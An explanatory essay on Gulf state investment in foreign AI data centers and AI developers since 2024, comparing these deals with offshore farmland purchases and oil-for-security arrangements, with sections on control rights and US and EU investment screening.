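# Sovereign investment in foreign computing power, compared with offshore farmland and oil-for-security deals

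## What the deals are and how they can be compared

Since 2024, several states, most of them oil and gas exporters on the Persian Gulf, have put large sums into data centers, AI companies and computing capacity abroad. Governments have long looked abroad for things they feared running short of. Food importers have bought farmland in other countries, and oil exporters have traded oil for military protection. Those older deals have decades of results and the computing deals have very few, so the older ones may seem a useful guide to how the computing deals will turn out.

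On 21 July 2026, investors completed their takeover of Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas company with sites across the United States and Latin America, at a value of about $40 billion, according to Invest with Abu Dhabi's *MGX, AIP and BlackRock's GIP complete acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). The buyers were MGX, a technology investor from Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE); Global Infrastructure Partners, part of the American asset manager BlackRock; and the AI Infrastructure Partnership. MGX invested both directly and through the partnership, which it founded with BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia. Aligned Data Centers' *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025) lists Kuwait's state fund and Singapore's Temasek as anchor investors in the partnership.

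The simplest explanation for such a purchase is that the state wants income. Aligned keeps its chief executive, managers and Dallas headquarters, and the buyers promised it "operational independence". Their announcements claimed no share of computing time for Abu Dhabi or Kuwait. *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that data centers attract state funds because they earn steady income under long contracts, and because oil states want other sources of wealth. If income is the only motive, Aligned is an investment like a toll road, and comparing it with farmland explains little. But a state might also want a reserved claim on computing capacity, a say in who gets it, or goodwill from the US government, which decides whether advanced chips reach Abu Dhabi at all.

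### Compute and the layers of a data center

Compute is processing capacity for AI, supplied by specialised chips. The industry often measures it by the electrical power a site can draw, since power limits how many chips can run there. Aligned has 6.4 gigawatts in operation or planned. By comparison, all the data centers in Saudi Arabia had a capacity of 0.467 gigawatts in early 2026, according to official data cited in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026).

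AI companies use compute mainly for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips need very fast connections and are usually close together. Inference uses a finished model to answer users' requests. Each request occupies few chips, and a company can spread the work over many sites. Frontier training capacity is compute that is large and connected enough to develop the most advanced models, including running the experiments behind them.

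A total in gigawatts is therefore a poor guide to what an investor could do with the capacity. Aligned's 6.4 gigawatts is a great deal of compute, but it is spread across 51 campuses rather than housed in one machine. The campuses average about 125 megawatts each, though single sites can be much larger, and the company has broken ground on one of 540 megawatts in Texas.

Different parties may hold different parts of a site, which include the land and its power supply, the building and its cooling, and the chips and the network that joins them. An operator runs the data center or its cloud service, and a tenant rents the capacity and decides what runs on it. In November 2026, the investment firm Blackstone's data-center trust bought 75% of 13 Amazon data centers (Dina, 2026, *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres*). Amazon leased the buildings back, so it remained their user after the ownership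 changed. In Abu Dhabi, the AI company G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners, according to G42 (2025).

Aligned sits low in this stack. It designs, builds and operates sites for large cloud companies, newer firms that rent out AI chips, and other businesses. Big customers in this trade commonly install their own chips and decide what to run on them. Aligned's owner therefore has little influence over which models are trained, unless a contract gives it more. An offtake right, a contractual right to a share of what an asset produces, would do that. A farm's owner can hold such a right over grain, and a data center's investor could hold one over computing time.

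### Who the investors are

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. The term "state-backed investor" covers both these funds and companies that a state owns or controls.

Three of the investors belong to Abu Dhabi. Mubadala is one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds. G42 started in 2018 under the Royal Group of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, now the emirate's Deputy Ruler, and Mubadala acquired a stake in 2020, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Mubadala and G42 set up MGX together in March 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and the government council that announced its creation and makes Abu Dhabi's policy on AI infrastructure and investment, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*.

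Not all the money in these companies comes from the state. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42, but Microsoft is a minority shareholder and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on the board (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*). MGX raised $49 billion for a fund with investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*).

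In May 2025 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched HUMAIN, an AI company that it owns. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund's board and HUMAIN (PIF, 2025). The state oil company Aramco has since signed a non-binding agreement to take a minority stake, according to Arab News' *Aramco agrees to take minority stake in PIF-backed AI firm Humain* (2025). HUMAIN grew mostly on state money and is now looking for outside investors, with a stock-market listing planned by 2029.

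The Qatar Investment Authority and the Kuwait Investment Authority are sovereign wealth funds. The Kuwaiti fund takes part in the AI Infrastructure Partnership and also has an infrastructure arm, Wren House, which the law firm Milbank advised in connection with the Aligned purchase (Milbank 2026).

State ownership alone does not show what an investor wants. Some sovereign wealth funds operate at arm's length from their governments and seek only returns, as Morgan Lewis points out, while others follow state policy. MGX and HUMAIN are close to their governments, since a ruler or his deputy chairs each board. That makes a strategic motive plausible in any given deal but doesn't prove there was one.

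### Gulf money abroad and American data centers in the Gulf

The Aligned purchase puts Gulf money into data centers in the United States, which makes it the host state, the country where the data centers are. MGX has also bought OpenAI shares and backed Stargate, the $100 billion American data-center venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX part of $40B Aligned Data Centers acquisition* (2025).

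Meanwhile, American companies are moving into data centers in the Gulf, where the Gulf state is the host. The largest project is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that will house big American cloud companies and serve customers in the region and in poorer countries beyond it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025). Stargate UAE is part of the same program.

The term "Gulf AI investment" covers deals with quite different risks. Drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. Aligned's buildings in Virginia face no such danger, but they are subject to American law, and the US government could restrict or seize them.

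Governments have nonetheless deliberately tied the two kinds of investment together. Under the AI agreement of May 2025, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, repeated the promise in November 2025, when Washington approved chip exports to the company. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promotes the arrangement as a "Two-Way Investment Street", in which Emirati companies buy American chips for use at home and help to pay for compute in the United States.

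Taken literally, the deal would oblige the UAE to support at least five gigawatts of capacity in America if the full five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is built. The White House's summary gives no rule for counting that capacity. Buying an existing company might satisfy the words "invest in", even though the purchase alone adds no capacity.

Each side has a reason for the link. The UAE needs chips, which require American permission, usually an export licence, and Washington wants capital. When the US export-control agency loosened its rules for the UAE in July 2026, it cited military cooperation first and then Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The White House had put Emirati direct investment at $35 billion in 2023. Growth can't explain so wide a gap, so the larger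 figure presumably includes other kinds of holdings, or money that the UAE has promised but not yet spent.

G42's permission to buy advanced chips without a licence is also temporary. It expires in April 2027 unless G42 becomes an American company or wins a new approval. Hancock reports that G42 executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American firms. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* argues that each Emirati concession so far has won a temporary permission.

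Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN plans to use investment abroad to attract customers to the kingdom. Its planned venture fund of at least $10 billion will back only companies willing to use Saudi data centers for part of their computing or to place staff in the country.

A data center in Virginia may bring Abu Dhabi chips as well as rent. No public document shows that the Aligned purchase was made in exchange for any particular shipment, but the agreements show that both governments treat investment in America and chips for the Gulf as parts of one bargain. Valuing the Aligned deal by its rent alone could therefore miss what the state was paying for.

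### Farmland abroad and oil for protection

In an offshore resource-security deal, a state uses assets or commitments in another country to secure something it fears running short of. This excludes purchases a state makes only for profit, so whether Aligned qualifies depends on whether it was bought only for the rent it brings in.

In the farmland deals, a country that imports much of its food buys or leases land in a country with more soil and water. The Gulf states, which have little of either, have been among the buyers. Buyers fear that the world market will fail them in a bad year, because prices will jump or exporting countries will keep their harvests at home. A farm the buyer controls is supposed to provide food without relying on that market. For that to work, the crop has to grow, the host state has to let it leave, and people living on or near the land have to tolerate the arrangement.

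An oil-for-security deal is an exchange between governments that requires no purchase of land. An exporter with plentiful oil and a weak army keeps supplies flowing to a strong state, and often spends part of the proceeds on that state's weapons or invests them in its economy. In return, the strong state offers arms, bases and some expectation that it will fight if an enemy attacks. The best-known case is the relationship between the United States and Saudi Arabia since the Second World War. Much of what each side receives is a promise that no court can enforce.

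The computing deals resemble both the farmland deals and the oil-for-security deals. MGX owns property in another country, as the farmland buyer did. The UAE, like the oil exporter, supplies something Washington wants in return for something only Washington can grant, but it supplies capital rather than oil.

Another oil comparison reverses the roles. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) examine oil concessions, contracts that gave American and British companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East in the twentieth century. They argue that governments now buying "sovereign" AI systems from foreign companies may expose themselves to similar vulnerabilities. This argument is relevant to the American data centers in the Gulf but hardly at all to Aligned.

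### Seizure and state capture

The phrase "host-state capture" can mean two opposite things. One is seizure, in which the host state nationalises a foreign-owned farm or data center, freezes it, or takes effective control by order, at the foreign investor's expense. The risk of seizure is closely related to what economists call the obsolescing bargain, the tendency of an investor's bargaining power to fall once its money is sunk in the host country.

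The phrase can also mean that the investor captures the host's government. State capture in this sense means shaping a government's rules or decisions by giving private benefits to officials or elites, which harms the host's own citizens. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Democratic staff of the US Senate's banking committee, alleges something of this kind. By the staff's account, Emirati officials and entities put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the January 2025 inauguration, and the administration then took at least ten policy actions that benefited the UAE. The report is partisan, and the order of events does not establish that the investment bought the policy actions.

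A single deal can carry both risks. An investor who fears seizure has all the more reason to seek friends in the government.

### When a pattern repeats

Almost any two foreign investments look alike if they are described generally enough. A pattern should therefore count as repeated only if the same mechanism, meaning the same chain of causes, operates under the same conditions.

A state's farm abroad and its data center abroad can both fail it in an emergency, but the causes may differ. In a famine year, the host may ban grain exports because it needs the grain for its own people, and it can enforce the ban because it controls the borders and ports. The results of a computation leave by cable, and no hungry population competes for them as it does for wheat. A data center may be more likely to fail the state because tenants have already rented all the capacity, or because the host's government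 forbids the foreign user access. A full data center would be a failure of contract, which has no parallel in the farmland case. An access ban would resemble the grain ban in that the host controls what leaves, but without the same shortage behind it. An investor could guard against a full data center by writing a better contract, but that would not prevent an access ban.

Most of the computing deals are under three years old. If no host has seized a foreign-owned data center, the mechanism may be absent or may not have had time to work.

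Computing deals plainly differ from oil and farmland deals in that the chips come from outside the host country, while oil and soil are already there. Yew and colleagues list this among the limits of their own analogy, noting that oil companies went to governments to reach a resource in the ground, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. A host that nationalised an oil field gained a reserve that could produce for decades. If a host seized a data center, its chips would age within years, and the country that controls the supply could refuse to replace them.

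The difference is only partial, because electricity and land are still tied to a place, and cheap power is a large part of what the Gulf offers American cloud companies. The difference matters most for the United States. In the Aligned deal, the host state also controls exports of the chips that the investor's home country wants, and is that country's main defense partner. Countries that lease out farmland seldom have such leverage over the governments behind their tenants.

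## Who has bought what since 2024

Most of the large overseas computing deals by Gulf states since 2024 involve Abu Dhabi, usually through MGX. They range from the purchase of a whole data-center company to small stakes in companies that train and sell AI models. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait take part less often, usually as one of several investors.

Most of the sums in the table are for whole deals, including money from partners and lenders, so they overstate what the states themselves put in. The exception is HUMAIN's $3 billion, which is its own money. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

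| Investor | Host | Asset | Sum | Stake | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, plus Kuwait's fund and Temasek through the AI Infrastructure Partnership | United States, with sites in Brazil, Mexico and Chile | Aligned Data Centers | About $40 billion, plus $5 billion for expansion | 100% for the whole group | Closed July 2026; running and expanding |
| MGX | United States | Vantage Data Centers | — | Minority | Closed; large Texas campus under construction |
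| MGX | United States | Stargate joint venture | $7 billion expected from MGX and Oracle together | Minority | Announced January 2025; reportedly inactive a year later |
| MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia | France | Fouju campus, 1.4 gigawatts planned | About €8.5 billion | Joint venture | Works due from September 2026; first phase early 2028 |
| The same four | France | Second site, 3 gigawatts in all | Roughly as much again | Joint venture | Announced June 2026 |
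| Khazna, with Eni | Italy | Milan campus, 500 megawatts | — | — | Announced |
| G42, with Microsoft | Kenya | Geothermal-powered data center and related projects | $1 billion | — | Announced May 2024 |
| Qatar Investment Authority, with Blue Owl | — | Data-center investment venture | Over $3 billion | — | Announced September 2025 |
| AI Infrastructure Partnership, with IFM | Australia, Japan, Malaysia | Stack's Asia-Pacific data centers | Up to $25 billion | — | In talks, September 2026 |
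| MGX | United States | Shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceX) | — | Minority | Closed |
| HUMAIN | United States | Shares in xAI (now SpaceX) | $3 billion | Minority | Closed February 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | United States | Shares in xAI and Anthropic | — | Minority | Closed 2024 and 2025 |

### Aligned, Vantage and Stargate

Aligned is by far the largest completed purchase. The sellers were funds run by the Australian firm Macquarie and its co-investors, so the purchase price mostly paid for an existing company. Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced a further $5 billion for new capacity when the deal closed.

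The $40 billion is Aligned's enterprise value, which counts a company's debts as well as its shares. The buyers probably spent much less of their own money. The AI Infrastructure Partnership aims to invest up to $100 billion, with $30 billion from its investors and the rest borrowed. If the Aligned deal had the same proportions, the buyers would have put in about $12 billion. They have not announced how they divided the shares, though a person familiar with the sale said MGX would be the biggest shareholder, according to The Information's *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers*.

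Aligned's stated capacity needs the same caution because it includes both running and planned sites. When the buyers agreed the deal in October 2025, Semafor put the total at more than 5 gigawatts across 50 facilities. Nine months later it was more than 6.4 gigawatts across 51 campuses. The total grew quickly with hardly any new locations, which suggests that much of it has not been built yet.

MGX is also a partner in Stargate, which has produced much less under its original plan than the partners promised. In January 2025, they announced that they would spend up to $500 billion. OpenAI and SoftBank were each to put in $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX were expected to contribute a combined $7 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate*. MGX's planned contribution was therefore below 1.4% of the $500 billion.

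More than a year later, the joint venture had hired nobody and was not developing any data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then arranged sites under the Stargate name through separate deals with Oracle and with SoftBank. MGX may never have transferred its share of the $7 billion out of Abu Dhabi.

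MGX is still connected to one of those sites because it bought a minority stake in Vantage, an American data-center developer that is building a campus near Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such projects through satellite images and company documents, projects in *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) that the campus will have 1.4 gigawatts of capacity and cost $53 billion. It found no computing power online there in July 2026. Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI will use them, and MGX owns part of the company that provides the building. MGX's investment may be a very small fraction of the $53 billion.

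### Campuses in France, Italy and Kenya

MGX is building an AI data center campus in France through a joint venture with Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral, and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank. The site is at Fouju, a village southeast of Paris, and the reported investment is €8.5 billion (about $10 billion), according to Akin Gump's *Nvidia and MGX to Establish What Will Be Europe’s Largest AI Data* (2025).

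The Campus IA project went from announcement in May 2025 to permits in about 15 months. In January 2026, the French grid operator agreed to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027, with a 700-megawatt step before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). The local authority's timeline, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), lists environmental permits in July 2026, a building permit on 28 August, the start of works in September, and the first three data centers in early 2028. An early construction order for the substation and shared works was worth more than €120 million, according to Clemessy's *Eiffage selected for deployment of shared infrastructure on the Fouju Campus* (2026). That is under 2% of the planned investment.

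The earliest customer for this Emirati-backed capacity is Mistral, a French company that also owns part of the venture. It has reserved up to 200 megawatts, which could take most of the first power connection.

In June 2026, almost three months before Fouju had its building permit, the partners announced an expansion to 3 gigawatts across France. A second site would double the initial investment, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026). The partners had not yet chosen the site. MENA Startup Digest put the initiative at €7.5 billion, which is hard to reconcile with doubling the initial €8.5 billion unless the figure covers only the second site.

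The Italian project is at an earlier stage and has only been announced so far. Khazna, an Abu Dhabi data-center company linked to G42, and the Italian energy company Eni plan a 500-megawatt campus in Milan. Middle East AI News' *MGX-led consortium completes $40 billion Aligned buyout* lists the campus among MGX-related projects.

In Asia, the AI Infrastructure Partnership and IFM, an Australian investment manager, were in exclusive talks in September 2026 to buy data centers from the American company Stack, as Warner reported in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (2026). Such talks do not always lead to a purchase. In 2024 MGX joined a bid for AirTrunk, an Australian data-center company, but lost to a rival group.

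Kenya is the only poorer country in the table with its own project. In May 2024, Microsoft and the Gulf company G42 announced a $1 billion program there, centered on a planned geothermal-powered data center at Olkaria. The center was meant to host a Microsoft cloud region for East Africa, so most of its output would go to nearby customers. By contrast, Gulf states that lease farms in Africa generally want the harvest shipped home.

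Qatar has mostly worked through partners. In September 2025 its investment authority and Blue Owl, an American asset manager, announced a venture of more than $3 billion to own data centers. Kuwait holds a stake of undisclosed size in Aligned through the AI Infrastructure Partnership.

### Shares in AI developers

Purchases of shares in AI developers have been completed much faster than the campuses, which need building permits and power lines. MGX has bought into three direct competitors. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX co-led a $122 billion fundraising round at OpenAI, its fifth follow-on investment there, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At Anthropic, MGX co-led a $30 billion round, joined a $65 billion round and bought more shares when the company listed on the stock market.

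Those four rounds total $237 billion, but that figure does not indicate how much MGX paid. Rounds this large have many investors, and even a co-leader may supply only a small part of the money.

After Anthropic listed its shares, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake at the closing price on 19 November 2026. The stake was worth more than that, because its value also included what MGX had paid for it.

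HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's AI company, put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion funding round in February 2026, shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX (Hancock, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, 2026). HUMAIN called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI. It supplied 15% of the round, but its share of the whole company was far smaller, and the merger reduced it further. HUMAIN's xAI shares then converted into shares in SpaceX, which has since listed. It now owns a small part of SpaceX, which rents out computing capacity as well as launching rockets.

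The Qatar Investment Authority and Oman's state fund both invested in xAI's December 2024 funding round. Anthropic also named the Qatari fund as an investor when it raised $13 billion in September 2025.

### Whose money MGX invests

MGX raised its $49 billion fund from sovereign wealth funds in the region, pension funds and other large institutions, as Dina reported in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026). Abu Dhabi has long invested its own oil wealth abroad, but this time it asked others to add their money. MGX is therefore partly an asset manager with clients, which makes it harder to see its investments as the strategic purchases of a single state.

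Outside investors limit what a state can do with a fund. A North American pension fund gains nothing if Abu Dhabi gets more chips. If MGX overpaid for a data center to please Washington, its outside investors would bear part of the loss and be less likely to join a second fund. So the more outside money a deal contains, the less plausible it is that the deal serves only the state's security.

But MGX usually chooses the purchases, not its outside investors, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Abu Dhabi can therefore direct more money than it supplies, as long as the deals look profitable. How much more is unclear, because MGX described its investors by region without giving their shares. The regional sovereign funds among them might include Abu Dhabi's own.

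MGX has said that the fund invested in 14 companies, but it can also own assets outside the fund. If the fund holds the Anthropic shares, other investors will receive part of the $20 billion gain, so less of it will go to Abu Dhabi than if MGX owns the shares directly.

In September 2026, Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's financial center, announced a still larger figure of more than $100 billion in AI-focused capital (ADGM, 2026). The announcement first described the money as "deployed" by institutions based there and later as "held" by them. Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, pointed out that these are different claims, because deployed money has already bought something and held money may not have.

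Dina put MGX's fund at roughly half the total. Finance Magnates' *ADGM Workforce Grows by Nearly 2,000 in Q2 as Licenses Near 14,000* noted that ADGM did not identify the assets or explain its calculation, so Dina's figure only compares sizes. The $49 billion consists of commitments, which investors in such funds usually pay in stages as the manager finds deals, so MGX may not yet have received or spent some of it. ADGM also counted financial companies that use AI but add no computing capacity, including one working on reinsurance.

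The $100 billion is therefore a poor measure of compute bought abroad. Adding it to the deals in the table would probably count some of the same money twice.

### Rich hosts, poor hosts and new capacity

Three physical projects in the table have a known host, a published sum and a deal that has moved beyond talks: Aligned at $45 billion including the expansion money, Fouju at about $10 billion and Kenya at $1 billion. I leave out Stargate because the joint venture may have spent nothing.

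On those figures, about 98% of the money goes to rich host countries and 2% to a poor one, Kenya. The rich hosts' true share is slightly lower, because Aligned also has sites in Brazil and Mexico and does not publish their value separately. Counting only closed deals would raise that share, because the Kenyan program would drop out. Vantage and Milan have no published sums, but both would add to the rich hosts' total.

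Farmland investors often went to countries much poorer than their own, where a foreign government could have a lot of influence. Most of the computing money has gone to countries with strong courts, their own security reviews and far larger economies than the UAE's. The experience of poor countries with farm deals is therefore a better guide to computing investments in Kenya than to those in Texas.

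The split between physical capacity and shares is harder to work out. The published sums for the three physical projects total $56 billion, but that includes partners' money and debt. The published sum for shares is HUMAIN's $3 billion, which leaves out MGX's spending. MGX's Anthropic holding alone was worth more than $20 billion in November 2026, while all of Aligned's buyers together may have put in about $12 billion. By current value, the Gulf states may well own more in AI developers than in foreign data centers.

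Buying physical assets does not necessarily create new ones. Of the $56 billion, $40 billion went towards the takeover of Aligned, an existing company. When an AI developer sells new shares, the money goes to the developer, and Anthropic planned to spend part of its $65 billion round on more computing capacity. MGX's share purchases may therefore have paid for more new compute than its part of the Aligned takeover did, although the developer decides how to use that compute.

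### Other states in the same market

Gulf funds compete and cooperate with public investors from countries that have no obvious reason to fear a shortage of compute. The American firm Blackstone and the Canada Pension Plan's investment board beat MGX's group to AirTrunk in a deal worth about A$24 billion. Ontario's teachers' pension fund and GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, invested in Anthropic in the same round as Qatar. Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, is on the same side as MGX in the Aligned deal.

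Canadian pension funds buy data centers for the returns, which they use to pay pensions. When they bid for the same companies as MGX, an observer can't tell from the choice of asset which bidder has a strategic purpose.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests more passively. It owns small stakes in thousands of listed companies, including the large technology firms, and its rules generally keep it out of unlisted ones. It could gain from the AI boom without leading a fundraising round or buying a data center. MGX's concentrated investments give it closer relationships with a few companies but carry more risk.

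China's state-owned telecom companies control working capacity abroad, unlike most Gulf investors in the table. China Mobile, for example, runs data centers in Singapore and Europe and sells services from them.

Some Gulf investors should not be counted as sovereign because they are private. DAMAC, a Dubai property company owned by the businessman Hussain Sajwani, promised at least $20 billion for American data centers in January 2025. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investor in SpaceX, is harder to classify because it is listed on the stock market but Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it too.

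### The case for ordinary investment

MGX describes its purchases in the language of fund management. It set up its fund to offer "highly curated exposure to the AI thematic" through "disciplined investments", according to PYMNTS's *MGX Pursues AI Infrastructure Investments With $49 Billion Fund*. Its spokesperson said it bought into Anthropic repeatedly to keep its average entry price attractive. When its directors reviewed the portfolio in October 2026, they noted revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI and faster growth in SpaceX's income from leasing computing capacity.

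The portfolio largely fits that description. An investor who expects AI to be profitable but can't tell which developer will win has good reason to own shares in several. MGX has also bought into Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications, and Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. Neither would supply Abu Dhabi with compute in an emergency. Even Mistral's reservation at Fouju makes commercial sense, since a data-center owner wants a large tenant before spending billions on construction.

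Gulf funds were also making large technology investments before compute became a matter of national strategy. In 2017, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala put money into SoftBank's $93 billion Vision Fund, which lost heavily on the office company WeWork. These earlier investments support the view that the funds are buying compute for profit.

The profit motive explains the American deals less completely, because it doesn't account for the UAE's promise in May 2025 to match its data centers at home with American ones. Five months later MGX and its partners agreed to buy Aligned. They might have bought it without the promise, in which case the government merely found a political use for a commercial purchase. Evidence that MGX paid more than rival bidders offered, or accepted worse terms, would suggest a strategic purpose, but the published terms of the deal don't show whether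 it did either.

Profit can also provide a kind of security. If compute becomes scarce, data-center owners can charge more rent, and developers that already have capacity may become more valuable. A state that had invested in them would then have more money just when it needed to buy compute. A food importer could protect itself similarly by owning shares in grain companies. But the money helps only if someone will still sell, and food importers bought farms abroad because they feared that exporters would stop selling.

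## What rights the money buys

A state that fears running short of compute needs more from an investment than a financial return. It needs the right to see what the machines are doing, direct some of their work, or stop it. The size of an investment is a poor guide to whether it grants any of these rights. A billion dollars of non-voting shares can give a state less control over computing than a modest contract that reserves time on the chips.

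### From limited partner to owner

The value of a right depends on what the company knows or decides. For example, a data-center company has information about its leases and power bills, while an AI developer decides which models to train. The table shows the rights investors usually get, though individual contracts can grant more or less.

| Right | In a data-center company | In an AI developer |
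|---|---|---|
| Limited partner's interest | See fund reports | See fund reports |
| Non-voting shares | See company accounts | See company accounts |
| Minority voting shares | See accounts; help elect directors | See accounts; help elect directors |
| Board seat | See leases and building plans, but not tenants' work; one vote on strategy | See training plans and budgets; one vote on strategy |
| Veto | Stop listed decisions, such as a sale | Stop listed decisions, such as a merger |
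| Full ownership | Direct construction and choose new tenants; stop existing tenants only within their leases | Direct or stop any computing work, within the law and existing contracts |
| Offtake right | Direct one's own work on the reserved share | Use a reserved amount of the developer's service |

A limited partner puts money into a fund that another firm, the general partner, manages. Kuwait's fund and Temasek may be limited partners in the AI Infrastructure Partnership. If so, they have no say over Aligned's tenants unless a side agreement gives them one.

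A board seat is usually the weakest right that gives an investor regular access to confidential plans. A director of an AI developer can learn when the next training run starts and how much compute it will use. Directors owe legal duties to the company and can't freely pass its secrets to the shareholder who appointed them, but a breach would be hard to detect. Some investors take an observer's seat instead, which lets them attend meetings without voting.

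Vetoes usually cover large corporate decisions rather than daily computing. A veto over the annual budget would be an exception, because it could delay a developer's spending on chips.

Leases limit the control that comes with full ownership of a data center. On purpose-built sites they typically run for ten years or more, according to Freshfields' *The Digital Gold Rush*. Tenants may have first refusal on empty space and the right to block a sale of the site or to step in after certain failures. The law firm's example of a service guarantee is 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

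The owner may still control the building's power supply. But if it cut off a tenant to help its home government, it would lose rent and probably face a lawsuit. It would also gain little usable compute if the chips belonged to the tenant.

An offtake right avoids that problem because it gives the holder computing time directly. The clearest example in MGX's portfolio is Mistral's priority access to the French campuses, which Varghese reports. MGX has announced no equivalent right for Abu Dhabi.

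### Investment screening in the United States and Europe

Investment screening is government review of foreign purchases on security grounds. The US screening body is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury. CFIUS can clear a deal, negotiate conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it. It can also review unreported deals, even after they close.

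CFIUS can review any transaction that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. A minority stake can give control if it comes with power over important decisions. The committee can also review smaller stakes in sensitive businesses, those with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a role in important decisions. Data centers may count as sensitive businesses if they hold sensitive personal data or serve government and defense customers, according to Morgan Lewis. The firm adds that some sovereign funds invest as limited partners and keep their stakes passive to limit the committee's jurisdiction.

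Most filings are voluntary, but an investor must file at least 30 days before closing if a single foreign state holds 49% or more of the investor and the investor is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. For a fund with a general partner, the 49% threshold applies to the state's share of the general partner. A state could therefore supply most of a fund's money without triggering this requirement if an independent firm manages the fund.

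It is unclear whether the rule applied to Aligned. That depends on how much of MGX Abu Dhabi owns, what share of Aligned's votes MGX acquired, and whether Aligned counts as a sensitive business. CFIUS keeps filings confidential, so any conditions it set are not public either.

Those conditions take the form of a mitigation agreement, a binding contract that reduces a security risk. It may bar the foreign owner from certain data, require American citizens in security posts, or give the government a say in choosing directors. An investor can thus own all of a company and still have no right to see parts of it. In its America First Investment Policy of February 2025, the Trump administration called for fewer open-ended agreements and more conditions that a company can complete by a set date.

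The same policy called for a fast track, now named the Known Investor Program, for investors from allied and partner countries. Since May 2025, CFIUS has run a pilot with a sample of its most frequent foreign filers, who voluntarily answer a long questionnaire before they have a deal to submit. In February 2026, the Treasury asked for public comments on the full program. An official expected it to start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

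The program offers faster reviews but doesn't exempt investors from them, since it leaves the committee's legal powers unchanged. Under the Treasury's proposal, applicants would need past filings, a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard. They would also have to disclose partners and business in those countries and the sources of their hardware and software, according to Mondaq, a legal publisher. These criteria would favor an Emirati company that had removed Chinese equipment, as G42 did with Huawei's. A fund can therefore increase its access to American companies by changing how it acts elsewhere.

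The European Union has no equivalent committee with power to block a deal. Under its 2019 regulation, member states and the European Commission share information and can comment on a case, but the host country decides. MGX therefore deals mainly with French authorities over Fouju, and Khazna with Italian ones over Milan. Many countries treat data infrastructure or cloud services as sensitive, but their thresholds and deadlines vary widely. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on stricter rules that would require every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive fields, including AI. National governments would still make the final decision, and the rules would apply only after a transition period.

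### G42's stake in Cerebras

Cerebras, a California company that makes very large AI chips, shows what can happen when an investor gives up its votes. G42 provided more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue and planned to buy more than 22 million of its shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS about the sale of voting shares. Cerebras disclosed the filing in September 2024 while preparing to go public, and the pending review delayed its listing for months.

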